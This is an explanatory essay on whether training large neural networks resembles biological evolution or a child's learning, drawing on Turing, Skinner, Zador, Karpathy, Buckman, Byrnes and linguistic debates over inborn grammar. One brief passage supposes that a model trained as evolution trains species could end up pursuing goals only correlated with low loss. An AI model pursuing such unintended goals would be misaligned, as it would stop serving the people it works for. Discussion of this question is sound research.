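# Is training a large neural network more like evolution or like a child's learning?

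## Evolution, development and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from many simple connected units, that produces text one piece at a time. What it can do depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Engineers do not pick these numbers by hand. They start from random values and let an automatic procedure correct them, step after step, against more text than anyone could read. For GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro (2026), in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, put the reading time at about 2,855 years without a break. (They got the number from ChatGPT, but it is about right for 300 billion word-pieces at 150 words a minute.)

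A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the data used to train a large language model, and people explain the gap with two rival analogies. On the evolution view, training a network corresponds to the evolution of a species, and the network's lifetime begins only when someone uses it. On the lifetime view, training corresponds to learning within one life, and the engineers' work of designing networks and discarding the bad designs corresponds to evolution. Some researchers think neither analogy fits.

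### Phylogeny, ontogeny and two kinds of development

Phylogeny is the evolutionary history of a lineage across generations, and ontogeny is the development of one individual from conception to death. The German zoologist Ernst Haeckel, who coined both words in the 1860s, also held that an embryo passes through the forms of its ancestors. Biologists have since dropped that idea, and the comparison with neural networks does not depend on it.

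Ontogeny includes two processes that arguments about AI often conflate. Maturation is growth that unfolds from inherited instructions, such as a tadpole growing legs. Learning is change caused by experience, such as a child coming to speak French because the people around it do. The two are hard to tell apart in a real animal. Rittinger, Rodríguez and Escalante (2024), in *Heuristic test reveals little effect of learning and maturation*, tried to do so by feeding newly hatched cellar spiders ants (difficult prey) or fruit flies (easy prey) and timing how long each spiderling took to wrap its catch in silk. They reasoned that improvement from meal to meal within one growth stage would point to learning, and improvement across a moult, when the body gets bigger, to maturation. Overall, they found little sign of either. An ant took about 198 seconds to wrap and a fly about 129, and most of the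 changes in speed came from switching the prey.

Linguists have argued for decades over how much of grammar is learned and how much matures. Dutch speakers shorten *dat is* ("that is") to *das* in some sentences but never in the Dutch for "I know what that is". Similarly, English speakers say "that's good" but not "I know what that's". Because parents don't teach this, Noam Chomsky and his followers conclude that grammar mostly matures, and that hearing speech triggers the process much as food lets a body grow without determining its shape. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro complain that the debate over language models has mixed up maturation, learning and evolution. If a network reaches good grammar by something like evolution, they argue, its success is no evidence that children can learn a language from a blank slate.

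Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that "learning" has different technical meanings in neuroscience and machine learning. In neuroscience it is a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, so the wiring of the retina, which needs no experience, does not count. In machine learning it is any process that extracts statistical regularities from data and stores them in a network's weights. By the second definition, evolution is learning too, so we can't infer which biological process training resembles just because engineers call it "learning".

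### What natural selection needs

Natural selection drives much of phylogeny, and the usual account of it has three ingredients: individuals vary; the variation is heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population; and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. This is roughly the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1978 formulation, one of two that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* compares. Darwin illustrated the process with wolves. Those with longer legs catch more prey, starve less often and raise more cubs, which inherit the long legs, so the trait spreads over many generations.

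The ingredients also have to occur together in the same individuals. Suppose some long-legged wolves have many cubs with ordinary legs, while other long-legged wolves have few cubs, all of them long-legged. Long-legged wolves may then have more offspring on average, and offspring may tend to resemble their parents, yet the pack may not change at all. The philosopher Samir Okasha therefore asks for a direct link between how many offspring a parent has and what those offspring are like. A population that selection holds at a steady mix of types can also meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving.

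The list does not mention genes. Theorists have applied it to the immune system and the spread of ideas, and it is general enough that one can at least ask whether a neural network in training satisfies it.

### How a language model is made

Before training starts, engineers choose the architecture (which units connect to which), how to cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the quantity that training will reduce. These choices make up much of the network's prior, or what a learner brings to its data before seeing any of it. An animal's prior would include inherited brain structure, expectations and drives. The network's weights are still random numbers at this stage.

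Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage. The network receives a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself contains the answer. The error measure, or loss, is the average surprise at the true next token:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the weights, T for the number of tokens, and pθ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token almost the same probability, so its loss is about 10.8. When a network gives the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69.

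Gradient descent then changes the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇L

The gradient ∇L holds one number for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. If raising a weight would raise the loss, the update lowers the weight, and vice versa. The learning rate η keeps each step small. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, so every weight changes at once, each by its own amount. Real training runs repeat refined versions of this rule on batch after batch of text.

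The resulting network can continue text but is not necessarily useful. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, people write or select requests with good replies, and engineers apply the same loss and update to those replies.

In the next stages, the model's outputs are scored instead of being compared with a right answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they prefer, and training shifts the language model towards outputs that network scores highly. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass its tests. The model makes many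 attempts, a checker marks them, and the update makes the successful ones more likely.

The developers then release the model, normally with its weights fixed. It can still adapt through in-context learning. If a user gives it three invented words with their meanings, it will use them correctly in the next sentence, though its weights haven't changed. The words won't carry over to a new conversation unless someone has saved them and pastes them in again.

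No point in this sequence corresponds to birth, and Zador notes that neither "lifetime" nor "experience" has a clear meaning for an artificial network. He describes two nested processes in animals. Evolution, the outer loop, shapes the brain over generations, and learning, the inner loop, happens within one life. A language model has at least three such processes. Engineers revise designs over years, gradient descent adjusts weights over weeks or months, and in-context learning happens within a single conversation. Much of the dispute is about which two of these three to match with evolution and learning in animals.

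### Turing's child machine and Skinner's pigeons

The comparison is about as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might program it directly in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He preferred to program a child's mind and educate it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets."

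Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a mutation to fix it.

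These identifications apply to trying out successive machines. Teaching any one machine is education, a division close to the one the lifetime view makes today. But Turing did not fully separate evolution from education. Later in the same section he describes learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, suggests adding a random element to the search, and remarks that evolution uses one too. He also points out that the information reaching a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot exceed the number of them given. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has a similar limit, since a page of working may receive a single pass or fail, whereas pre-training supplies a correct answer at every token.

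In "The Phylogeny and Ontogeny of Behavior" (1966), reprinted in *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (Skinner, 1969), the American behaviourist B. F. Skinner treated both evolution and individual learning as shaping by consequences. Reinforcement makes an act more frequent within one animal's life, while survival and reproduction make it more frequent in a species. Neither can strengthen behaviour that has not yet occurred. A rat must press the lever once for some other reason before food can encourage it to press again, and an animal must utter a cry before the cry can spread as a warning.

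Skinner thought complex behaviour needs intermediate steps in both evolution and learning. His rat learned to drop a marble down a tube because the experimenter first rewarded it for rolling a marble over any edge of the cage floor, then over one small section of the edge, then over that section slightly raised. The eel's electric organ may have helped it to sense objects long before the current was strong enough to stun prey. Both processes also produce useless traits. A hungry pigeon that gets food every twenty seconds, whatever it does, develops a pointless ritual, and Skinner thought useless inherited structures were just as inevitable.

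Skinner also warned against relying on the parallel. The two processes act at different times and in different ways, and he thought it dangerous to describe their products in the same terms. Spiders spin webs and men set nets, and both catch food, but well-adapted behaviour does not show which process produced it. A language model's fluency is likewise compatible with either analogy, so one has to look at how it arose. Skinner cared about origins because they bear on how behaviour can be maintained or changed. In a later paper, *Selection by consequences*, he allowed that this kind of causation also occurs "in machines made by living things".

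### What hangs on the choice

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If pre-training corresponds to a childhood, language models have very poor sample efficiency, and researchers should look for the flaw. If it corresponds to evolution, the training text also has to supply what an animal inherits from its ancestors, and a fairer test is how quickly a trained model learns something new. Even then the comparison is only approximate, because an animal's inheritance has to fit in its genome, which is far too small to list every connection in a large brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

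In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen treats the shortfall as real and finds the common explanations weak. He doubts that the amount people see and hear explains it, because most of that input is redundant and deaf or blind people often have normal fluid intelligence. He also doubts that children's ability to choose what they learn from explains it, because they also choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Yet he finds that networks learn roughly as quickly as people in narrow like-for-like comparisons. Some of these comparisons involve in-context learning, which fits the evolution view, but others involve networks trained on child-sized datasets, which fit it less well.

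The energy comparison likewise depends on whether training is compared with a child's development or with evolution. A large training run uses far more energy than one brain consumes while growing up, but it may use little compared with all the animals that lived and died as that brain evolved. Developers also train a model once and run it many times, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning.

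The choice of analogy also affects what goals people expect a trained system to have. Natural selection favoured humans for their inclusive genetic fitness, which is their success in passing on their genes, including the copies that relatives carry, yet humans use contraception. If training resembles evolution, a model could likewise end up pursuing things that were only correlated with low loss during training. If training resembles an upbringing, more depends on what the learner finds rewarding, much of which animals inherit. Skinner discusses chicks that learned to peck a key because pecking brought their adopted "mother" closer. He suggests that chicks may inherit a tendency to find closeness rewarding more than a habit of following. A network with random weights starts with no such tendencies, whereas children have many, so experience of raising children may be a poor guide to how a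 network will turn out.

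## The case that training plays the part of evolution

The evolution view starts from the fact that a newborn animal can already do many things, whereas a network with random weights can do nothing useful. If evolution gave the animal its initial abilities, something has to give the network comparable ones, and training is the obvious candidate.

### What animals can do at birth

Children cannot learn to recognise objects the way engineers once trained image systems, with huge numbers of labelled examples. Zador points out that one system that answers questions about pictures needed more than ten million of them. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many answers. Some researchers think children instead rely on a powerful, undiscovered way of learning without labels. Zador allows that this may be partly right, but many animals have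 too little time to learn much by any method. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Humans are unusual in having such a long childhood.

Some of his best evidence comes from deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups fostered by a mother of another species still grow up to dig like their biological parents, so they can't be copying the mother who raised them.

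Zador also explains why selection should favour inborn skill. Suppose two species perform equally well as adults, but one reaches 98% of that level at birth while the other starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More of the first species survive the month, and they breed sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes faster than inherited behaviour can. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

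On this account, most of the data behind an animal's abilities came from its ancestors' lives. Zador describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the number of offspring, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for how engineers train networks. But he only partly supports the evolution view, because he thinks training a network has to take the place of both evolution and an animal's learning during its lifetime.

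It is also less clear how much is inborn in vision than in burrowing. The simulations in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* suggest that a general-purpose learning system could acquire object recognition by gradually fitting itself to what a newborn sees. The paper likens this fitting to natural selection, even though it would happen within one lifetime. A resemblance to natural selection is therefore not enough to show that training corresponds to a species' evolution.

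### The cold start

People often complain that a two-year-old can recognise dogs after seeing two of them, while a network needs thousands. The blogger gibipara92 (2021) replied that the child has seen millions of dogs through the eyes of its ancestors, since those who were slow to tell dogs from wolves were eaten. A child may well inherit a visual system that is quick to sort animals into kinds, though not a memory of any dog.

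In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, makes a similar argument about language models. He is responding to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wants machines to learn from their own experience, as he thinks squirrels do, without first imitating a huge number of web pages. Karpathy doubts that animals learn that way. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to start by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning system does. He thinks that much of what people call animal learning is maturation, and most of the rest resembles fine-tuning a brain that already works.

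A network has the same cold start problem. Its billions of weights start out random, and it needs frequent corrections before it can learn much from occasional rewards. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can train the network on huge amounts of internet text, which provides a correction at every token. Karpathy therefore writes that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", with reinforcement learning on more realistic tasks to follow.

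At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that starts by hitting keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of pre-trained language models, and they work far better. AlphaZero mastered Go without seeing any human games, so starting from scratch can work in some settings, but Karpathy considers Go too simple and closed for us to learn much from it about the real world. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning needs a strong prior in messy environments. It is weaker evidence that the prior has to come from something like evolution, since a good education would also help.

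Interviewing Karpathy the same month, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that evolution doesn't really give us knowledge, but an algorithm for finding it. The genome is too small to hold much more, he said, whereas pre-training fills a network with facts. Karpathy agreed that Patel was right to push back. He answered that pre-training both stores facts and builds the internal circuits that the network uses for in-context learning and problem solving, and that only the circuits correspond to what Patel thinks evolution provides. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back because models rely on them too much, and he would like to remove many of them and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". He prefers to call the finished models ghosts rather than animals.

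### Gradient descent as evolution, context as experience

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, the AI researcher Jacob Buckman argues that gradient descent corresponds to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning. He lists four ways in which AI training looks strange compared with human learning, and thinks all four disappear under this mapping.

Networks are trained first and then used, whereas people learn all the time. The two look more alike if we count evolution as the training phase of human intelligence and life as the phase of use. Networks also need several orders of magnitude more text than any person reads, which seems less odd if we compare that amount with the experience of all our ancestors.

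A person can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, whereas fine-tuning a network takes a large dataset and reinforcement learning takes a vast amount of trial and error. In Buckman's analogy, both are further evolution, so we should expect them to be slow. Explaining something in the prompt is the equivalent of explaining it to a person, and models often respond to that at once.

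The last oddity is catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning a network on one skill can wreck its performance on another, whereas human skills fade gradually. Buckman says that evolution can forget catastrophically too, and one of his readers jokingly cited our lineage's loss of the ability to breathe underwater after *Tiktaalik*, a fish with limb-like fins. This is the loosest of the four matches. Lineages usually lose an ability over many generations, often because it has stopped being useful, while a short bout of fine-tuning can damage skills that users still want.

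The mapping also works best for fast human learning. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, point out that people sometimes infer a rule quickly and at other times learn incrementally, by trial and error. Learning the violin, for example, happens within a lifetime, but it takes years of practice and looks more like gradually adjusting weights than like reading a prompt.

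In-context learning may also resemble training more than the phrase "human learning" suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the examples in a prompt as temporary training data and the network's pass over them as a learning procedure. Karpathy thinks this procedure may involve a little gradient descent. He recalls a study in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line, asked it to continue the pattern, and found something like gradient descent in its internal workings. If he is right, the outer and inner loops can both run the same kind of algorithm, and Buckman's mapping would then have to rest on how the loops are nested.

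Buckman concedes two weak points in the analogy. Large models have more parameters than human DNA could hold, and a model at the start of a session, the analogy's equivalent of birth, is far more capable than a baby. He suggests that training may store more in the weights than evolution stored in DNA. The second weakness is more serious. No baby is born knowing French or chemistry, so pre-training must cover much of what people learn in school as well as what they inherit. Buckman calls the analogy the best framing he has found but expects a better one to replace it eventually.

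### Testing the mapping in small networks

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested a version of this mapping. They compared a network's weights to a genotype and in-context learning to plasticity, the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different conditions. Water fleas, for example, grow a protective helmet and tail spine if they detect chemicals from predators. Biologists expect plasticity to evolve when conditions keep changing and reliable cues are available, and evolution to fix the trait when conditions are stable.

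The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on two tasks. In one, the network was given ten points from a wave and had to predict another. In the other, it had to give the current label, 0 or 1, of a handwritten character. The prompt included a labelled example of the same character, so the network could either copy that label or use the one stored in its weights. The researchers varied how quickly the right answers changed during training and how reliable the prompts were. They then tested the networks with prompts that contradicted the current training task, to see whether the outputs matched the prompt or the weights.

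The results mostly matched the biology. Networks relied on their weights when the task was stable, and on the prompt when the task kept changing and the prompt was reliable. In the stable character task, they often started by using the prompt and later switched to their weights. The researchers compare this switch to a fruit fly experiment by Conrad Waddington. He bred flies that developed unusual wings after a heat shock, and eventually their descendants developed these wings without the heat shock.

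The one clear exception was that networks kept using perfectly reliable prompts even when the labels never changed. Biologists would expect plasticity to disappear in that case, because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that a transformer may need almost no resources to maintain in-context learning, or that learning to store the labels in the weights is hard.

These experiments support the comparison between weights and genes, but they don't show that gradient descent is a form of selection. A student also memorises things that stay fixed, such as the multiplication table, and looks up things that change, such as train times, within a single lifetime.

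### Have language models evolved a grammar?

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro come to the evolution view from linguistics. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's ladder of four kinds of creature. Natural selection fixes the behaviour of Darwinian creatures, such as a spider that spins webs. Skinnerian creatures try things and repeat what brings a reward. Popperian creatures can test ideas in their heads before acting, and Gregorian creatures use tools made by others, above all language.

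The two linguists classify language models as Darwinian. In their analogy, the possible weight settings are the population, a fixed archive of human text is the environment, and prediction error is the selection pressure. They compare RLHF to sexual selection because human preferences add a further filter. In their view, training isn't Skinnerian, since the model is not an agent that acts in an environment and receives rewards.

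That is a fair description of pre-training, but in reinforcement learning a model does act and receive rewards. A finished model can also adapt during a conversation, which a purely Darwinian creature cannot do. Patel finds models most impressive when they notice that an approach is wrong and backtrack, which looks rather like what Dennett's Popperian creatures do.

The linguists' main target is Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), he disputes the Chomskyan view that much of grammar is inborn, arguing that language models master grammar although nobody built grammatical principles into them. He asked ChatGPT to turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question. This requires moving the second "is" to the front, which means treating "the accordion that is being repaired"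 as a unit. ChatGPT answered correctly. Piantadosi concludes that a learner can discover this kind of structure from text and doesn't need to be born with it.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro answer that a trained model's grammar corresponds to the grammar that Chomsky thinks children are born with, so the model is not an argument against inborn grammar. They suggest that models and humans may be a case of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits under similar pressures. But models train on text that is a product of human grammar, so a closer biological parallel might be a hoverfly that has evolved to look like a wasp, which needn't resemble the wasp internally.

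If the analogy is only partial, as Zador and Karpathy think, the linguists' inference may still hold, depending on which claim Piantadosi's evidence is meant to refute. Some linguists held that no procedure could recover grammar from examples without strong built-in constraints. A language model is evidence against that claim whether its training counts as learning, evolution or something else.

Whether children need inborn grammar is a separate question. Piantadosi acknowledges that models train on at least a few thousand times as much language as children receive, so their success doesn't show that a child could manage without inborn help. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, make this objection based on the data gap alone. Christiansen (2025), who is more sympathetic to statistical learning, adds that children learn through interaction,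 with continuous feedback and social cues. The models' success therefore doesn't refute the linguists' conclusion about children, but the evolution analogy adds little support for it.

The data gap might close, however. Piantadosi suspects that most of the training text teaches models about meaning and the world, and cites research in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words picked up most features of syntax. He predicts that, with small changes to their architecture, networks will be able to learn language from as much data as a child gets. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro could not easily call that evolution, because they rely on GPT-3's thousands of years of reading to put training on an evolutionary timescale, whereas a person could read 100 million words aloud in about fifteen months without a break.

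The linguists also argue, without relying on the analogy, that networks are not blank slates, because their architecture makes some patterns easier to find than others. They call this a "digital genome". *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) also denies that language models are general learners. Piantadosi accepts that every learner has biases, but asks whether they are specific to language. Transformers also learn from audio and video, so their biases seem unlike an inborn grammar.

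### What the view predicts

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say that if models have evolved something like an inborn grammar, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data. It should also struggle with an invented language that breaks the rules of universal grammar. Some of Piantadosi's critics say that language models can learn such "impossible" languages. But training a new network on one wouldn't test the prediction, because on the evolution view that network would have evolved in a different world. The test would be to give a small sample of the new language to a model already trained on human languages.

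The evolution view also implies that heavy data use should not count against a model. This is a rule about which comparisons to make, since no amount of training text could contradict it.

The claim that learning in context should be fast is easier to test. Patel estimates that a version of Meta's Llama 3 model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of its training text. When it reads a prompt, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space, not how much the model has learned. Still, Karpathy observes that models answer questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt than when they rely on what he calls a "hazy recollection" of their training.

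The lifetime view can also explain fast learning in context, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter. An experienced programmer may pick up a new programming language in a weekend thanks to years of practice. Karpathy's proposal to strip out a model's facts might help to separate the two explanations. Pre-training would look more like the evolution of an ability to learn if the stripped model still learned new things quickly, and more like an education if it became slow to learn.

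## The case that training is learning within one lifetime

Engineers don't write a language model's weights, but they do write the program that trains it. On the lifetime view, that program corresponds to a genome and running it corresponds to a childhood. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, makes a detailed case for this mapping. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can match people at most mental work.)

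### The genome as code

Byrnes accepts that training resembles evolution in one way. When engineers train an agent to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm, usually gradient descent, repeatedly edits an inner algorithm, which takes the screen as input and outputs moves. When brains evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. But Byrnes does not conclude from this that training will produce AGI in the way that evolution produced people.

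That story combines three claims, and Byrnes doubts that all three will hold at once. The first is that people write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one. The second is that the search does most of the design, so the programmers may not know how the inner algorithm learns. The third is that the inner algorithm then works without the outer one, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution.

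Byrnes prefers a mapping in which the human genome corresponds to the code for training and running the Pac-Man agent. Learning within a lifetime corresponds to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained agent. Engineers take the role of evolution, and Byrnes calls this "intelligent design, not evolution".

The genome resembles the training code because both specify how learning will work before it begins. Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (last revised January 2026) lists what genes could give a brain that has yet to learn anything: rules for changing the connections between neurons, rules for producing output, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Engineers specify much the same things when they choose the update rule, the architecture, and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The loss function corresponds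 to inborn drives, since both determine which changes count as improvements.

In *Where the bitter lesson ends*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2024), argues that a self-driving car's code shouldn't contain references to traffic cones, because human DNA contains none and people learn about cones from experience.

One of Byrnes's readers suggested restoring evolution to the analogy as the competition among code libraries for users and prestige. Engineers do copy, alter and discard designs, but they choose changes for a reason, as Turing noted. They can also combine ideas from unrelated projects, whereas wolves can't take a leg design from an unrelated species. And engineers test few designs at full size because, as Quintin Pope notes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, one big training run is a better use of computing power than millions of tiny ones.

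### Why people would write the learning algorithm

Byrnes expects people to design AGI's learning algorithm themselves, partly because they have always worked this way. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested prototypes, rather than running an automated search through many generations of random body plans. People also wrote the well-known learning algorithms.

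Byrnes argues that gradient descent suits image classifiers better than learning algorithms, because automated search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier can run thousands of times a second, and it has to capture the shape and colour of trucks and everything else it recognises. A learning algorithm may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and it works by fairly simple principles, such as that things are often made of other things.

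A search gets information only from its trials, so slow trials limit how much it can learn. If each candidate algorithm had to build a common-sense picture of the world from nothing, as Byrnes thinks a baby's brain does, he would expect each trial to take at least weeks or months. The outer search might then get only dozens of bits of information, enough to tune a few settings in a human design but not to invent a new one. By comparison, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, learned from many gigabytes of information.

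Byrnes also expects a learning algorithm that emerges inside a network to run slowly. If it has to sort a list and nobody planned for that, training may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices, but ordinary code would be much faster. He thinks the total slowdown could reach several orders of magnitude. One reader expected it to be far less than tenfold if engineers choose an architecture that suits the hardware.

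### Automated search and the bitter lesson

Other readers complained that Byrnes had ignored existing research on automated search. They cited Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes using algorithms to generate AI instead of building it by hand. Clune thinks this may be the fastest path to general AI, and points out that Darwinian evolution, a simple process, has produced intelligence before. They also cited a 2021 project in which Co-Reyes and colleagues searched for new reinforcement learning algorithms and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects earlier predictions using later ones.

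Byrnes replied that this search had supplied at most 104 bits of information, which specified a loss function that would sit inside thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a search space that included known algorithms. He allowed that a few more such searches might lead to AGI, but he counts them as adjustments to a human design.

The objection weakens Byrnes's forecast more than it weakens the lifetime view. If an automated search invented a learning algorithm by running many candidates, the search would correspond to evolution, and each candidate's training would still correspond to a lifetime.

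Readers also cited the "bitter lesson", Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods which improve with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Byrnes takes this as advice against programming in facts about the world, such as that tyres are black or that a chess queen is valuable. He doesn't think it rules out writing learning algorithms, since all of Sutton's successes involve algorithms that people wrote. Hotz's remark about traffic cones fits this reading.

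The readers made a stronger argument about precedents. One pointed out that machine learning, unlike aircraft design, already relies on massive automated search, and that trained networks have improved enormously with little change to their training algorithms. Byrnes partly agreed but added that inventions such as the transformer had also mattered.

### Prompts as working memory

GPT-3 was a harder case for Byrnes, because nobody had programmed its capacity for in-context learning. Buckman compares in-context learning to human learning, but Byrnes compares it to what a brain can do without changing its synapses, the connections between neurons. If you saw a banana hat for the first time, you would immediately know what it was and roughly how much it weighed, because you already know about bananas and hats. He argues that you couldn't learn linear algebra that way, because too many of its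 concepts build on one another. In his mapping, gradient descent corresponds to changing synapses, and GPT-3 holds the prompt in a working memory much better than ours.

A reader replied that an AI might learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, without changing its weights. Byrnes doubted that stored notes could replace organised knowledge. Someone who repairs bicycles for a living learns thousands of connected facts, and the right ones come to mind when a chain slips.

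Byrnes admitted that this was probably the weakest part of his case. If training produced a model that knew a great deal and could also keep extending its knowledge by itself, he wrote, the evolution analogy might be fine. He thought this unlikely, partly because training does little to teach a model how to find answers it already knows. He also argued that engineers would have to solve the same problem twice, since the model would need one way of learning during training and another during use. Models can now work out far more with fixed weights than GPT-3 could, so this concession matters more than it did in 2021.

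### Infancy as pre-training

If a training run corresponds to a childhood, some part of childhood should resemble pre-training. *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet, 2024) proposes that early infancy does. A foundation model is a large pre-trained network that engineers can adapt to many tasks.

Cusack and colleagues argue that human babies' brains are not especially immature at birth, even though babies take about a year to walk, far longer than a colt. They use a model of 271 events in brain development, such as the formation of neurons, across 18 species of mammal. The events happen in a similar order in each species, but birth comes early in the sequence for mice and relatively late for humans. This challenges the traditional explanation for late walking, which is that walking upright requires a narrow pelvis, so babies, with their big heads,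 have to leave the womb while their brains are still immature.

Brain imaging also suggests that babies' brains process a lot of information at an age when babies can't do very much. A newborn's large-scale wiring is already substantially similar to an adult's, and within months parts of the brain respond selectively to faces, places and bodies.

The researchers suggest that babies spend this time on self-supervised learning, which means finding patterns in the input itself, without labels or rewards, as in next-token prediction. Until about eight months, babies know too few words to learn from verbal labels. They also can't move well enough to learn much from the results of large movements, but they can look, listen and feel. Work with simulated bodies suggests how this could help later. A network that learns to walk purely from rewards has to retrain completely to run, while one that first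 watches without acting can adapt to many tasks.

The evidence that infant brains already work is much stronger than the evidence that babies are helpless *because* they are pre-training. Cusack and colleagues review earlier studies and propose tests but do not run those tests. They also acknowledge that macaques, which have a shorter helpless period, seem to represent what they see much as humans do. And walking on two legs may simply take longer to develop.

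Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*, object that babies don't wait to start acting. Within weeks they cry to attract their caregivers, and between two and five months they begin making sounds to get adults to respond. If a longer passive stage led to better learning, early walkers should pay for it later, yet they tend to talk earlier too. (Faster development overall might explain both.)

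This is a good objection to a purely passive first stage, but the lifetime view doesn't require one. Babies may learn from prediction and from the results of their actions at the same time, whereas developers usually train networks on prediction first and add rewards later.

### Which parts of the brain learn from scratch

The lifetime view also has to explain the colts and spiders that need so little practice. Byrnes attributes inborn skills to a small part of the brain. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch. At first, like a network with random weights, it produces output that is no more useful to the animal than random signals. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the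 mouse run away. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem.

Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's movements and takes over only gradually, during the first year and beyond. This fits the idea that the cortex learns from the senses before it directs much behaviour. Byrnes also notes that the cortex looks broadly similar throughout, although different areas handle vision, language and planning, which would make sense if a single learning algorithm received different inputs in different places. But he admits that studies of newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, and even a newborn may have learned something in the womb.

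More recent support comes from maps of the cell types in the mouse brain. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, observe that the cortex and cerebellum contain huge numbers of neurons but relatively few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many specialised types. They propose that evolution expands the learning part by copying the same modules, much as engineers add parameters to a network, and expands the steering part by adding new types of cell for particular jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in time with breathing.

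These maps are good evidence that the two parts are built differently, but they don't show that the cortex starts out random, because genes could also store information in the way similar cells connect.

### What genes can specify

If the cortex does learn from scratch, it is hard to see how genes could give people values that involve learned concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) compares the problem to training an AI that values trees. The AI will presumably form a concept of a tree. But before training, nobody knows which parts of the network will encode that concept, so engineers can't write code ahead of time to find it and reward the AI for thinking about trees.

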